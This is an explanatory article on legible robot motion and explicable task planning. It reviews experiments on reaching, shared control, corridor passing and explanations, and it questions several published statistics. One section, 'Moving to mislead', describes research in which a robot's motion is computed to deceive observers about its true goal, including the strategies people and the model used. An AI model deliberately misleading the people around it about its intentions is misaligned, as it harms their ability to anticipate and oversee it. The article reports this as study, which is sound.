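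The paper reports another odd p-value for the difference in confidence between β = 40 and β = 320. The printed value is 0.45, but the test statistic beside it (t = 2.43, with 57 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02, so the evidence for a difference is probably stronger than the printed p-value indicates.

An engineer cannot just reuse the value of 40, because β is measured in the units of C and the best value depends on the layout of the scene. The experiments are better evidence for the general pattern that some exaggeration helps and a lot confuses people. They also made the observer's job unusually easy, because participants knew there were two possible goals, had nothing else to do, and watched in slow motion. People who work beside a robot have their own tasks, and other experiments have tested whether legible motion helps them.

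### What the robot still doesn't know

HERB shows how much depends on finding the right cost function, C. When five people each expect a different reach, no single cost function can describe all five reaches. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed letting people demonstrate how they think the robot should move, so that the robot could work out which cost function explained the demonstrations. In 2014 nobody knew how to do this reliably for arms with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa also tried letting people get used to the robot's way of moving. This helped when the robot moved efficiently by the squared-speed measure, but it had severe limits, especially with less natural motion.

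A second difficulty is that obstacles make legible motion harder to compute. The planner needs V_G, the lowest cost of reaching each goal from any point the hand might pass through. On an empty table, a simple formula gives V_G, and Dragan and Srinivasa could plan legible motion for a whole arm in real time. With obstacles, the robot has to solve a new planning problem for every point and every goal. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using rough estimates, since an estimate can be quite wrong about costs and still lead to a legible path.

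The planner may also settle on a path that no small change would improve, even though a very different path would be better. The result then depends on which path the planner starts from, and the usual choice, the most predictable path, can be a bad one even on an empty table.

Sometimes no path is very legible. Suppose the worked example had a third cup at (0, 4), between the other two, and the robot reached for that one. When the hand had gone a quarter of the way straight towards it, the middle cup's probability would be 0.34, barely above the initial 0.33. Swinging out to (0.5, 1) would make the right-hand cup the most probable. The robot would do better to show its goal with a light or a screen.

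All these calculations also assume that the observer can see exactly where the hand is. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that how a real person perceives the motion depends on where she is watching from. Someone sitting at the end of the table, in line with the two cups, would see a sideways swing as the hand moving towards or away from her, which is much harder to judge. They therefore propose adding the observer's viewpoint to the calculation.

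The final unknown is β, which Dragan and Srinivasa suggested the robot could learn from the person watching or set according to how ambiguous the scene is. If the direct path already has a high legibility score, exaggerating the movement would not make the goal much clearer.

### Learning legible motion from examples

More recent systems learn from data instead of relying on a cost function designed by hand. *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on robots that share control with a user, briefly traces this change, listing inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from examples what a mover was trying to achieve, and reinforcement learning, which improves movements by trial and error. Some researchers have also trained models to predict which goal a human observer will infer. These models address the HERB problem more directly, because engineers no longer have to guess what people consider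 efficient.

The newest generators are diffusion models, which many image generators also use. They learn from example paths, then produce a new path by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 system, steers this process away from the wrong goal to produce the most legible path it can.

A robot doesn't always need the most legible path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* introduced a system with an adjustable legibility setting, from 1 (most legible) through 0 (predictable) to −1 (most ambiguous). Its developers generated many curved paths and ranked them by how strongly the positions on each path pointed to the true goal rather than the other possible goal, giving early positions more weight. One diffusion model learned to draw a path for any setting, and another learned to turn that path into movements.

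In simulated reaching tasks, the new system reached its target every time. The developers measured legibility partly by how far the hand stayed from the wrong goal, especially at the start. For one of the two targets in three dimensions, the system scored 3.88 at its most legible setting, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model. The most legible paths in the training data scored 3.94. At that setting, the system was therefore about as legible as Legibility Diffuser, and its main advance was the ability to choose other settings. The tests were only in simulation and involved no human observers, so it is unknown whether people would notice the difference.

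A robot with such a setting still needs a rule for choosing it. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses automatically between legible and efficient movement. It draws an imaginary ellipse around the area between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal falls inside the ellipse, the system treats the scene as ambiguous and the robot moves legibly. Otherwise the robot takes the efficient path.

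Jacquet Crétides and colleagues trained a general diffusion model on 200 simulated examples for each of two tasks, reaching for a block and driving to a place in a room. They left that model unchanged and trained two small add-ons, one on the most legible fifth of the examples and one on the most efficient fifth. They report that the combined system was more legible in ambiguous scenes and remained efficient in the others, which a designer would want if legible movement takes longer. But they too measured legibility by distance from the wrong goal.

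That measure has the same weakness as the original formula without its limit. In the worked example, the absurd path through (5, 1) would score very well, because its corner is 6.7 units from the left cup, compared with 3.6 for the corner at (1, 1). Learned systems are unlikely to produce such a path if their training data contains none like it, so the examples act as a rough trust region. Still, a better distance score would not show that a person had recognised the goal any sooner. The 2013 experiments used simpler methods, but they tested recognition by asking people.

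### Moving to mislead

A robot that can calculate what an observer will infer can also mislead her about its goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the same model of the observer but had the robot minimise the probability she would assign to its true goal. In the worked example, a robot reaching for the right-hand cup could start by moving to (−1, 1), where an observer would give that cup a probability of only 0.35.

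The researchers first asked six people and a professional animator to design deceptive paths for a simple robot. In about two thirds of cases, people exaggerated the movement towards the wrong object. In the rest, they switched back and forth between the two objects or kept the goal unclear for as long as possible. The model could reproduce each strategy when given a different objective. For example, keeping the two goals' probabilities as close as possible produces an ambiguous path.

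Dragan and colleagues then showed new viewers paths designed by the model, by ordinary people and by the animator. All of them were more deceptive than a baseline, and the model's paths were about as deceptive as the animator's. In a separate comparison, exaggerating towards the wrong object deceived people more than switching or staying ambiguous, but it was no longer the best strategy when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly in a game.

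There are harmless reasons to build a robot that moves deceptively. It could play against people in sports or encourage a patient to push harder in physical therapy, and an engineer could use the same calculation to find paths that would mislead people by accident. Deceptive movement sometimes improved people's impressions of the robot, but it could also damage their trust, especially if they thought the deception was intentional. Some people did not believe a robot could deceive them on purpose and explained its behavior another way.

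## Do people work better with robots that move legibly?

Recognising a robot's goal sooner helps the person working beside it only if she can use the extra time. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* by having 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot.

The robot fetched a coloured cup and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the participant had to know which cup the robot was reaching for before starting. Each round had four orders. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so participants had to infer its goal for the first and third orders but knew it for the second and fourth. The third order was the main test of whether participants could infer the goal from the robot's motion, because the back cups stood close together while the front cups were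 far apart.

Each participant did three rounds with the robot, one each with predictable, legible and functional motion. Dragan and colleagues call motion functional if it is planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions. For functional motion, the planner tries random arm positions and links the ones that avoid obstacles, so the arm may twist and wander on the way.

On the third order, people identified the cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. Legible motion made no difference on the first order, because a direct reach already made the goal clear.

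The time people took to put their last ingredient on the tray did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = .27). One possible reason, based on videos of the sessions, is that some participants picked the right colour early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which lost them some of the time they had gained.

Legible motion probably did save people a little time on their part of the job, despite this result. Of the 18 people, 15 finished sooner with legible motion, and a split that uneven would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the two kinds of motion were equally good. The published statistics suggest that the significance test treated the 54 trials as if they came from 54 different people, which makes a small but consistent difference harder to detect.

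### Two choices that shaped the result

Dragan and colleagues made all the robot's movements last equally long, so that people could not identify a cup sooner just because the arm reached it sooner. A legible path is longer, so the hand had to move faster to arrive on time. A robot already moving at its speed limit could not speed up, so its partner would have to wait. The study therefore shows how much sooner people recognised the goal, but not how much time the longer path would add.

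For the functional motion, the researchers used a random planner, which produces a different path each time it runs. They generated a small set of paths and chose the one with the lowest legibility score. At times the arm seemed to be heading for the wrong cup. Participants took much longer to identify the goal and finish their part, and they gave functional motion the lowest ratings on every scale. These results show how bad an unplanned path can be rather than how bad one typically is, so the comparison with predictable motion is a better test of legibility.

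In that comparison, legible motion got slightly higher ratings on most scales, including trust, but none of the differences was significant. People felt equally safe with both. Yet when they had to choose among the three programs, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible one.

Participants also tended to rate legible motion as closer to what they had expected, although it was less direct. Some called it "direct" or "efficient", and some described the direct reach as inefficient. Dragan and colleagues think people rationalised, assuming that whichever movement was easier to work with was the natural one. In an online follow-up, 16 people who did not have to infer a goal chose the direct reach as closer to their expectations about 70 per cent of the time. A questionnaire filled in after a shared task may therefore not distinguish predictable from legible motion.

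Participants read intentions into the functional motion too. One said the robot "tricked me", and a couple thought the functional program was the most intelligent of the three.

### Sharing the controls

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) measured the extra time that legible motion takes, which the tea study had obscured. Its system is meant for people with motor impairments who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot infers which object the user wants and helps her reach it. If the arm moves straight towards one of two neighbouring objects, she can't tell which one the robot has inferred, so she has to keep steering even when it is right.

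The legible version scores several possible directions of movement many times a second. One score measures how close a direction would bring the hand to the inferred object. The other measures how much more likely someone would be to choose that direction if they wanted that object than if they wanted the most similar alternative. A legibility weight sets the balance between the two scores, and a weight of zero gives ordinary shared control. Because the system chooses one small movement at a time instead of planning a whole path, it can respond as the user steers.

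The robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object:

User's share of control = 0.6 − 0.4 × confidence factor × closeness factor

The confidence factor rises from 0 to 1 as the robot's confidence goes from 60 to 100 per cent, and the closeness factor rises from 0 to 1 as the hand approaches. The user's input counts for half of the movement when both factors are 0.5, and a fifth when both are 1. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely.

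In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot across a screen towards one of two objects that were close together. Halfway through, the program paused and people had to say which object the robot had inferred they wanted. They were correct in 54 per cent of trials with ordinary shared control, which is close to guessing, compared with 96 per cent with a medium legibility weight and 99 per cent with a high one. When asked whether the robot had understood their intention, they said yes in 38, 96 and 99 per cent of trials respectively. The two results are linked, because people knew which object they wanted, and anyone who felt understood could name that object.

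The highest weight was not clearly the best. Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 3.9 out of 10 to 6.7 and then 8.4, but ratings of how well people collaborated with it rose from 4.3 to 7.0 and stayed there. Some participants found the most legible version too assertive. In the earlier video experiments, too, moderate exaggeration was enough.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their effort, measured by how hard they pushed the stick on average, by 27 per cent, but increased the average time per reach by 12 per cent, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. The published test statistic implies that all 15 people were slower on average with legible motion.

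*Legible Shared Autonomy* argues that users with motor impairments would accept an extra second of delay in return for less effort. That is plausible, but the participants rated intuitiveness and collaboration, not whether the reduced effort was worth the delay.

A fall in effort also means that people relied on the robot more, which is good only when it has inferred the right object. If the user wants a tissue but the robot confidently infers that she wants the cup beside it, an early swing towards the cup might reveal the mistake while it is still easy to correct. But a confident robot also takes more of the control, so she would have to push harder to correct it. The experiments show that legible motion helps people hand over control when the robot has inferred the right object. As the paper acknowledges, neither experiment tested confident wrong inferences, so they don't show whether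 legible motion also helps people stop a robot that is making a mistake.

### When is a slower robot worth it?

A 12 per cent delay in the robot's movement does not necessarily delay the whole job, because the robot and its partner may finish at different times.

Suppose a robot's direct reach takes 10 seconds and the person recognises the goal after 6. A legible reach takes 11.2 seconds, but she recognises the goal after 4. If her own part then takes 8 seconds, she finishes after 14 seconds with the direct reach and 12 with the legible one, so the legible reach saves the pair 2 seconds. If her part takes only 3 seconds, she finishes before the robot either way, and the legible reach delays the pair by 1.2 seconds.

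Legible motion therefore saves time when the robot would otherwise finish first and leave its partner hurrying to catch up. In the tea study, the robot generally took longer than the person, so she would have spent most of the time she gained waiting for the cup. But during the functional round, one participant who had been late to identify the cup called out "Wait for me!" to the robot. People may value not having to rush even when the order isn't ready any sooner.

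### Passing a robot in a corridor

A robot arm and its partner need to coordinate on an object, but a pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on and rarely cares where it will end up. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared movements that signal the robot's destination with those that signal its passing side.

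Researchers built a lab corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long and asked 45 people to play factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot always travelled the other way, so the two met face to face on each crossing. Every participant met five versions of the robot. One avoided collisions efficiently, and another also tried to make its destination clear. A third steered towards a passing side the researchers had assigned at random, while a fourth predicted which side the person would take and chose the other. The fifth, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side the person and robot were already moving towards.

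Goyal and colleagues measured how early the person and the robot resolved each conflict. They calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction, and counted the conflict as resolved once this predicted distance reached 0.8 metres and stayed at least that large. The conflict-resolution time runs from that moment to the closest approach, so a longer time is better.

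| Robot's behaviour | Conflict-resolution time, attentive people | Conflict-resolution time, distracted people |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Adaptive passing side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Fixed passing side | 1.22 s | Not tested |
| No added signal | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |
| Destination | 0.08 s | Not tested |

Signalling a side settled the encounter about a second earlier than sending no signal. People also changed speed less abruptly near all three robots that signalled a side. Signalling the destination did not help. In a corridor, the straight path to the far end is already the clearest sign that the robot is going there, so predictable and legible motion are the same. The signal told people nothing new, and it kept the robot on a narrow line towards the end of the corridor. Participants complained that the robot ignored where they were and that they seemed about to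 collide with it.

Participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and their ratings did not differ significantly among the five versions. This was probably the wrong question for a corridor, where people needed to know how the robot would pass them. Participants rated the two versions that adapted to them as more competent than the others. The fixed version was among those rated lower, although it settled encounters about as early as the adaptive one. One participant said it didn't adapt to their way of walking.

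Conflict-resolution time has two weaknesses as a measure of understanding. Goyal and colleagues added it after the experiment, although the ranking of the robots stayed the same when they varied the 0.8-metre threshold between 0.6 and 1 metre. And a robot that moves aside early increases the predicted distance even if the person hasn't noticed. Social Momentum did 23 per cent of the work of avoiding a collision, compared with 9 per cent for the robot that signalled its destination. But people did most of the avoiding in every version, so they probably moved earlier too.

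Without a signal from the robot, people tended to pass on the same side, and 69 per cent of all encounters ended that way. The robot that signalled a randomly assigned side broke this convention about half the time but still settled encounters earlier than the robots that signalled no side, so the benefit of signalling did not come only from following the convention.

### What happens when people aren't paying attention?

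Most models of legible motion assume that the observer is watching the robot. Goyal and colleagues add a parameter for inattention, λ (the Greek letter lambda), to the model of the observer:

P(g | movement) ∝ exp(−C / λ)

g is one of the robot's possible intentions, and C is the cost of the movement if g were the robot's real intention. Dividing by a large λ shrinks the differences in cost, so the observer learns less from what she sees. If λ is infinite, she considers every intention equally likely. As λ approaches zero, she becomes certain that the robot has the intention that best fits its movement.

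In the earlier two-cup example, the observer had a λ of 1 and gave the right cup a probability of 0.65 when the hand reached (1, 1). A distracted observer with λ = 3 would give it only 0.55. To make her as sure as the first observer, the robot would have to exaggerate its motion more, and so take a longer detour.

In their second study, Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people walk the same corridor while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. These participants reported about twice as much mental demand as the attentive group and walked more slowly. They met three of the robots: Social Momentum, the adaptive version and the one without an added signal.

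Both legible robots still settled encounters earlier than the robot without a signal. People also changed speed less abruptly near them, though this difference was significant only for Social Momentum. The slower walking lengthened each encounter, so the longer times in the table are not evidence that distraction made people better at avoiding robots.

The distracted participants' ratings, however, did not differ significantly among the three robots. Their answers were more uniform than the attentive group's, perhaps because each robot seemed good enough to them. A designer with only the questionnaires would have concluded that legibility made no difference to distracted people.

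The formula implies that a given movement should help distracted people less, but Goyal and colleagues found no evidence of this. They suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. More simply, the legible robots may have left more room, which helps someone looking at a phone whether or not she infers anything. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also did not measure anyone's λ, and Goyal and colleagues leave for future work a robot that estimates λ as it moves.

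### Feeling sure without being right

The distracted pedestrians behaved differently without giving different ratings. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) found that the reverse can also happen, with ratings changing but not behavior. It used techniques from animated films to make robots show when they were about to act. A robot that is still calculating its next move looks idle, and even robotics researchers had made that mistake and narrowly avoided a sudden swing of the arm.

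Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made short films of a robot opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering someone into a room and asking for help plugging itself in. In some versions the robot showed forethought, for instance by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before reaching for the handle. In some it also reacted to the outcome, slumping after a failure or rolling away briskly after a success. The researchers showed the films online to 273 people.

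Viewers who saw the robot show forethought were no more likely to describe correctly what it was about to do (p = .37). But they were more confident in their descriptions (an average of 5.69 out of 7, against 5.20) and found the robot more appealing and approachable. The test of correctness was crude, because an answer counted as correct if it contained one of two keywords, such as "open" or "enter" for the door. Only 29 per cent of descriptions of the ushering robot passed, against 84 per cent for the door. A better test might have shown some improvement in accuracy.

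A robot that reacted to its result seemed smarter whether it had succeeded or failed. On a scale from 1 to 7, reacting raised its score for competence and intelligence from 3.86 to 4.72, almost as much as succeeding did (3.86 to 4.74). Reacting to a failure could also help people notice that something had gone wrong, but Takayama and colleagues did not measure whether people spotted failures sooner.

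Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, applied related techniques to small drones that might one day inspect warehouses or help astronauts. A drone has no face or arms, so they changed how it flew. The drone could follow an arc instead of a straight line, speed up and slow down gradually, or move backwards briefly before setting off. After an initial study with animated videos, they had people work near a real drone. Participants preferred the modified flight, thought it more natural and felt safer near it.

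Moving backwards first makes the flight much longer. In the version for the videos, the drone backed up by about 30 per cent of the distance it was going to fly. Szafir and colleagues say this makes the flight 33 per cent longer, but that seems to leave out the return over the same stretch. On a 10-metre trip, a drone that backs up 3 metres then has to fly 13 metres forward, for a total of 16 metres. This adds 60 per cent to the distance, far more than the detour in most legible reaches.

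Slowing a robot's flight or reach to give people more time may not help. *Robo Toons* (Schmitt, Prahl and Ho, 2021) found that people expected robots to move quickly and were more afraid of slow ones, and that moderate exaggeration could increase trust and reduce fear. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, found that animation techniques improved both people's impressions of robots and their understanding of what robots intended to do. The results of Takayama and colleagues are a reason to consider those two benefits separately.

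### Are simpler movements just as clear?

Engineers may not need an elaborate planner to show a robot's intentions. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 comparison by Bodden and colleagues in which simple, straight movements could be as expressive as optimised legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. The paper also describes a study in which straight movements communicated intent better than curved ones.

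Kebüde and colleagues began by asking 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, both normally and in a way that made their choice as clear as possible to someone watching. The order varied between participants. They took an average of 750 milliseconds to reach the bottle when trying to be clear, compared with 650 otherwise, or about 15 per cent longer. They also opened their hand earlier relative to the whole movement, and many changed how they grasped the bottle, for example by taking the further one from above. But they rarely made the wide swing that a legible motion planner would produce.

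The researchers then showed 30 people videos of a simulated arm using different combinations of these cues and asked them to stop each video as soon as they knew the target. The score was the share of the video played before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 without any cues and 0.63 with exaggeration alone. A longer movement combined with a change of grasp lowered it to 0.46, and all four cues together gave the best result, 0.44.

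Part of the benefit of a longer movement may come from the scoring. Someone who recognises the target after one second has seen half of a two-second video but only 40 per cent of a video that lasts two and a half, so her score improves although she was no faster. The experimental setup could also explain the poor result for exaggeration. As Kebüde and colleagues acknowledge, participants saw the arm from a single viewpoint, on a flat screen that made depth hard to judge, and the arm always exaggerated sideways.

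Their results are still a useful check on the formula for legibility, which includes only the path of the hand. A person watching a real reach can also use its timing and the shape of the fingers, which did not vary in the original videos.

A robot can also signal its intentions without changing its path. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015), in *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*, compared drones using several signalling designs with a drone that gave no signal. Three of the designs helped people predict the drone's intentions faster and more accurately, without the extra distance that an anticipatory movement requires. But a signal has a drawback if people have to look away from their work to see it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* gives this as a reason to communicate through the robot arm's movement, which the user is already watching.

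### Outside the laboratory

Legible motion helps when someone needs to know the robot's next move and doesn't already, and this is the finding most likely to hold elsewhere. In the tea study, legible motion made no difference when the cups were far apart. Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional motion may be good enough for a factory robot whose human colleagues work at a distance in fixed roles. They also suggest that predictable motion suits people who work close to a robot but don't have to infer its goal. They recommend legible motion for ambiguous shared tasks.

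The numbers are less likely to hold in other settings. The corridor robot moved at 0.33 metres per second, about a third of the participants' walking speed, and people turned round at the sound of a gong. Goyal and colleagues note that the low speed probably let people concentrate on the listening task without worrying about a collision. Most of the participants were young people from one university who were fairly familiar with robots. The shared-control experiments had only two possible targets, placed to make the direct path as ambiguous as possible. A cluttered kitchen would have more objects, some of them in line with each other, and a path that swung away from one might point at another.

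Laboratory ratings of safety deserve particular caution. In the tea study, most people were willing to work while the arm twisted around in front of them, and Dragan and colleagues suspect that being in a laboratory made them trust the robot too much. People may reasonably assume that an experimenter won't let a robot hit them, but a warehouse worker has less reason to assume that the same movement is safe.

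Robots outside the laboratory will also misread people. The adaptive robot in the corridor predicted that a pedestrian would keep her current speed and direction. If she stops to read a message or steps aside for someone else, the robot may change sides and confuse her. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends testing robots with faulty observations and ambiguous human movements to reduce such sudden changes. When no movement can make the robot's intention clear, it should give way or ask.

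Each of these experiments lasted a session at most, and more experience could either increase or reduce the benefit. Someone who works with the same robot every day might learn to predict its direct reaches, which would make the detour a waste of time. Or she might stop looking back to check a legible reach, and so save the time that the tea-makers lost. Goyal and colleagues are now moving their robot into a university building, where it will operate around several people at once, and a swerve that clears the way for one person may block another.

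## How can a planning agent choose actions that people can follow?

A robot can make every reach legible and still puzzle people by doing things in a strange order. Planning software chooses that order. It starts from a goal, the current state of the world and a list of actions, with the effects of each action and the time or other resources it uses. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal using few resources.

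Legible motion depends on people expecting short paths, but their expectations about whole tasks are harder to guess. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has difficulty moving around, breaking the bulbs might be its easiest plan, but someone who didn't know about the difficulty wouldn't understand why it did so.

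### Acting as expected

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between two models. The robot plans with its own model of what it can do and what each action costs. The observer knows the goal, but she judges the plan by her mental model of the robot, which may be wrong. In explicable planning, the robot accepts a more expensive plan to narrow the gap. It looks for the plan with the lowest value of:

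cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the observer expects

The weight α sets how much efficiency the robot will give up to avoid surprising her. If α is zero, the robot takes the most efficient plan.

The robot can't directly observe a person's mental model, so Zhang and colleagues had it learn from labels. They assumed that people understand a plan by working out which task each action belongs to. Someone watching a rover might label its actions "collect", "store" or "observe". If the rover drives to a neighbouring square and straight back, the observer may find no task that explains the return trip and leave it blank. The explicability score is the share of actions that get a label. A statistical model learns from labelled plans to predict which actions people would leave blank, and the planner favours plans with few predicted blanks.

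The researchers measured how much longer the plans became using a simulated rover, with fixed rules in place of human labellers. In this test, the planner favoured plans in which an observer could predict the next task, and these plans also left fewer actions unexplained. They averaged 24.6 steps, about 6.5 per cent more than an ordinary planner's 23.1, although the paper reports an increase of about 10 per cent. The comparison covered only problems where the ordinary plan was likely to look odd.

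Thirteen people then watched videos of a real robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. In one problem, the least-effort plan moved two light blocks onto a heavy one, while the explicable plan lifted the heavy block instead. Over eight problems, people could connect 77.8 per cent of the actions in the least-effort plans with building the tower, compared with 97.3 per cent in the explicable plans. They rated the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the explicable plans 9.65.

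The benefit would probably be smaller for a typical tower, because the researchers again chose problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to seem strange. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the most efficient plan was already the most explicable.

*Explicability?*, a survey by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), identifies problems with using people's labels to measure what they expect a robot to do. Someone can often tell what an action is for without having expected it. People may also label a plan according to what they want the robot to do instead of what they think it will do. And labels from a group of strangers may be a poor guide to the expectations of the one person who has to work with the robot.

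### Changing what people expect

Sometimes the plan a person expects a robot to follow is very inefficient or impossible. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed that the robot should then keep its efficient plan and correct the person's mental model, a process they call model reconciliation.

Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk sees tucking as a wasted step. She may not know many other things about Fetch, but learning that it can't drive unless its arm is tucked is enough to justify this plan.

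To find such an explanation, the planner tries true corrections to the observer's model, starting with the smallest sets. After each change, it works out the best plan in the corrected model, and it stops when the robot's plan is just as good. Showing only that the plan would work isn't enough, because the observer could still ask why the robot didn't choose a better one.

The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she later finds out that Fetch must also lower its torso before driving. She doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically, so she expects a separate step for it and the plan looks wrong again. Explaining both facts at the start prevents this, and nothing else she learns about the differences between her model and the robot's will make the plan look wrong.

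Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems. In a block-stacking problem with ten differences between the models, the shortest explanations needed two or three facts and the durable ones three to five. In a delivery problem with five differences, almost every difference mattered, and both kinds of explanation needed four or five facts. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

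No people took part in these tests. The researchers created each observer's model by deleting parts of the robot's model at random. They also assumed that the robot knew exactly what the observer believed and that the observer could plan as well as the robot. A robot also can't always choose an explanation by length alone. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, notes that several explanations can tie for shortest and that people do not find them equally valuable.

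### Should the robot conform or explain?

Suppose a hospital robot has to take linen to a ward. The efficient plan uses a new service lift and costs 10 points. It differs by 4 units from what the nurse expects, which is that the robot will use the main corridor. The corridor plan costs 13. Sending her a message about the lift costs 2, mostly for the interruption, and removes the surprise entirely. If the designer charges one point for each unit of surprise, the totals are:

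| Choice | Cost of the plan | Surprise | Explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift without explaining | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Take the corridor as expected | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Take the lift and explain | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

Explaining has the lowest total. If the nurse is busy and the message adds 4 points instead of 2, that total rises to 14 and the robot should take the corridor. If the message adds 2 points but the penalty for surprise is less than half a point per unit, the robot should take the lift and say nothing. Someone has to decide how many minutes of the robot's time it is worth spending to avoid confusing a nurse.

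A robot can also do some of each. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that considers plans and explanations together. Every plan it offers must be the best one in the observer's corrected model, so no surprise should remain. Among those plans, it minimises:

number of facts explained + α × extra cost of the plan

In this formula, α is the weight on the robot's extra cost, so a high value makes the robot explain more, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' formula it makes the robot conform more.

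The researchers demonstrated the planner on a robot that searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside, whose map is out of date. She expects the robot to take a route that rubble has blocked. The robot can take an efficient route through a newly opened passage and tell her about three changes to the map, or it can clear some rubble, follow a route closer to the one she expects and tell her about one change. Even the most explicable plan needs some explanation here, because the robot can't take the route she expects.

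In the experiment based on this scenario, the robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and required explaining 2.5 facts. Compromise plans averaged 8.5 and required explaining one fact. Plans that fully matched people's expectations needed no explanation but averaged 16. If these were three plans for the same task, the robot should choose the lowest-cost plan and explain it fully when α is above 0.5, the compromise plan when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the plan people expect when α is lower. However, the averages come from different sets of maps, so they show the tradeoff only roughly.

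The formula also counts every fact equally and leaves out the effort of understanding it. A commander directing several rescuers may find one complicated change harder to understand than three simple ones. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a better formula would include the person's effort.

### What did people do with the explanations?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation with people in two experiments. In one, 22 students played the robot. Each saw 12 routes on an accurate map and had to justify them to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on it. Twelve students could mark as much as they liked and mostly corrected everything. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the shortest ones the algorithm would give.

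The students were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of alternatives. Some also left out facts that the teammate could work out by watching. Someone who sees a robot drive down a corridor doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear, so an explanation given afterwards can be shorter than one given in advance.

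In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. The people who asked for explanations usually judged the route correctly. They often recognised when an explanation showed only that a route would work, not that it was the best. Most people found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

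These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether explanations help people reject a dangerous plan, which is the most important question. Players faced a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that would fail, but none of the routes would have failed, so the experiment tested whether explanations could convince people that good plans were good. The rise in self-reported trust might also have come from practice with the game, because Chakraborti and colleagues did not describe a comparison group that received no explanations.

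People asked for explanations less often when the route matched their expectations, but they still asked about a third of the time. Each of these requests used 5 points and returned an empty explanation. The researchers attribute the requests to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the difficulty of finding the best route on a map. The result challenges the idea, repeated in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), that expected behaviour should need no further explanation, because a plan can be the best one in a person's mental model without her realising it.

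The exact rates are uncertain because the published counts add up to 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have produced only 324. The 2017 paper on balancing conformity and explanation reports on the same 27 people, so the two papers count as one experiment.

Nobody in these studies worked with a robot for long. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that as people get used to a robot's quirks, it will need to do less to match their expectations. Legibility should remain useful, because even someone who understands a robot perfectly may not know which goal it is pursuing today.

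### When actions can go wrong

A fixed list of actions is of limited use to a robot whose wheels may slip or whose route may be blocked. Planners often handle this uncertainty with a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- the states the world can be in
- the actions available in each state
- the probability of each possible next state after an action
- the reward for each action, which can be negative if the action takes time or energy

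The solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state to earn the highest total reward on average. The robot therefore has an action to take even if the previous one didn't work as intended.

To make a policy legible, the designer creates one such process for each goal the observer might think the robot has. The observer updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, as before. Her evidence is now the action the robot chooses in each state instead of the position of its hand.

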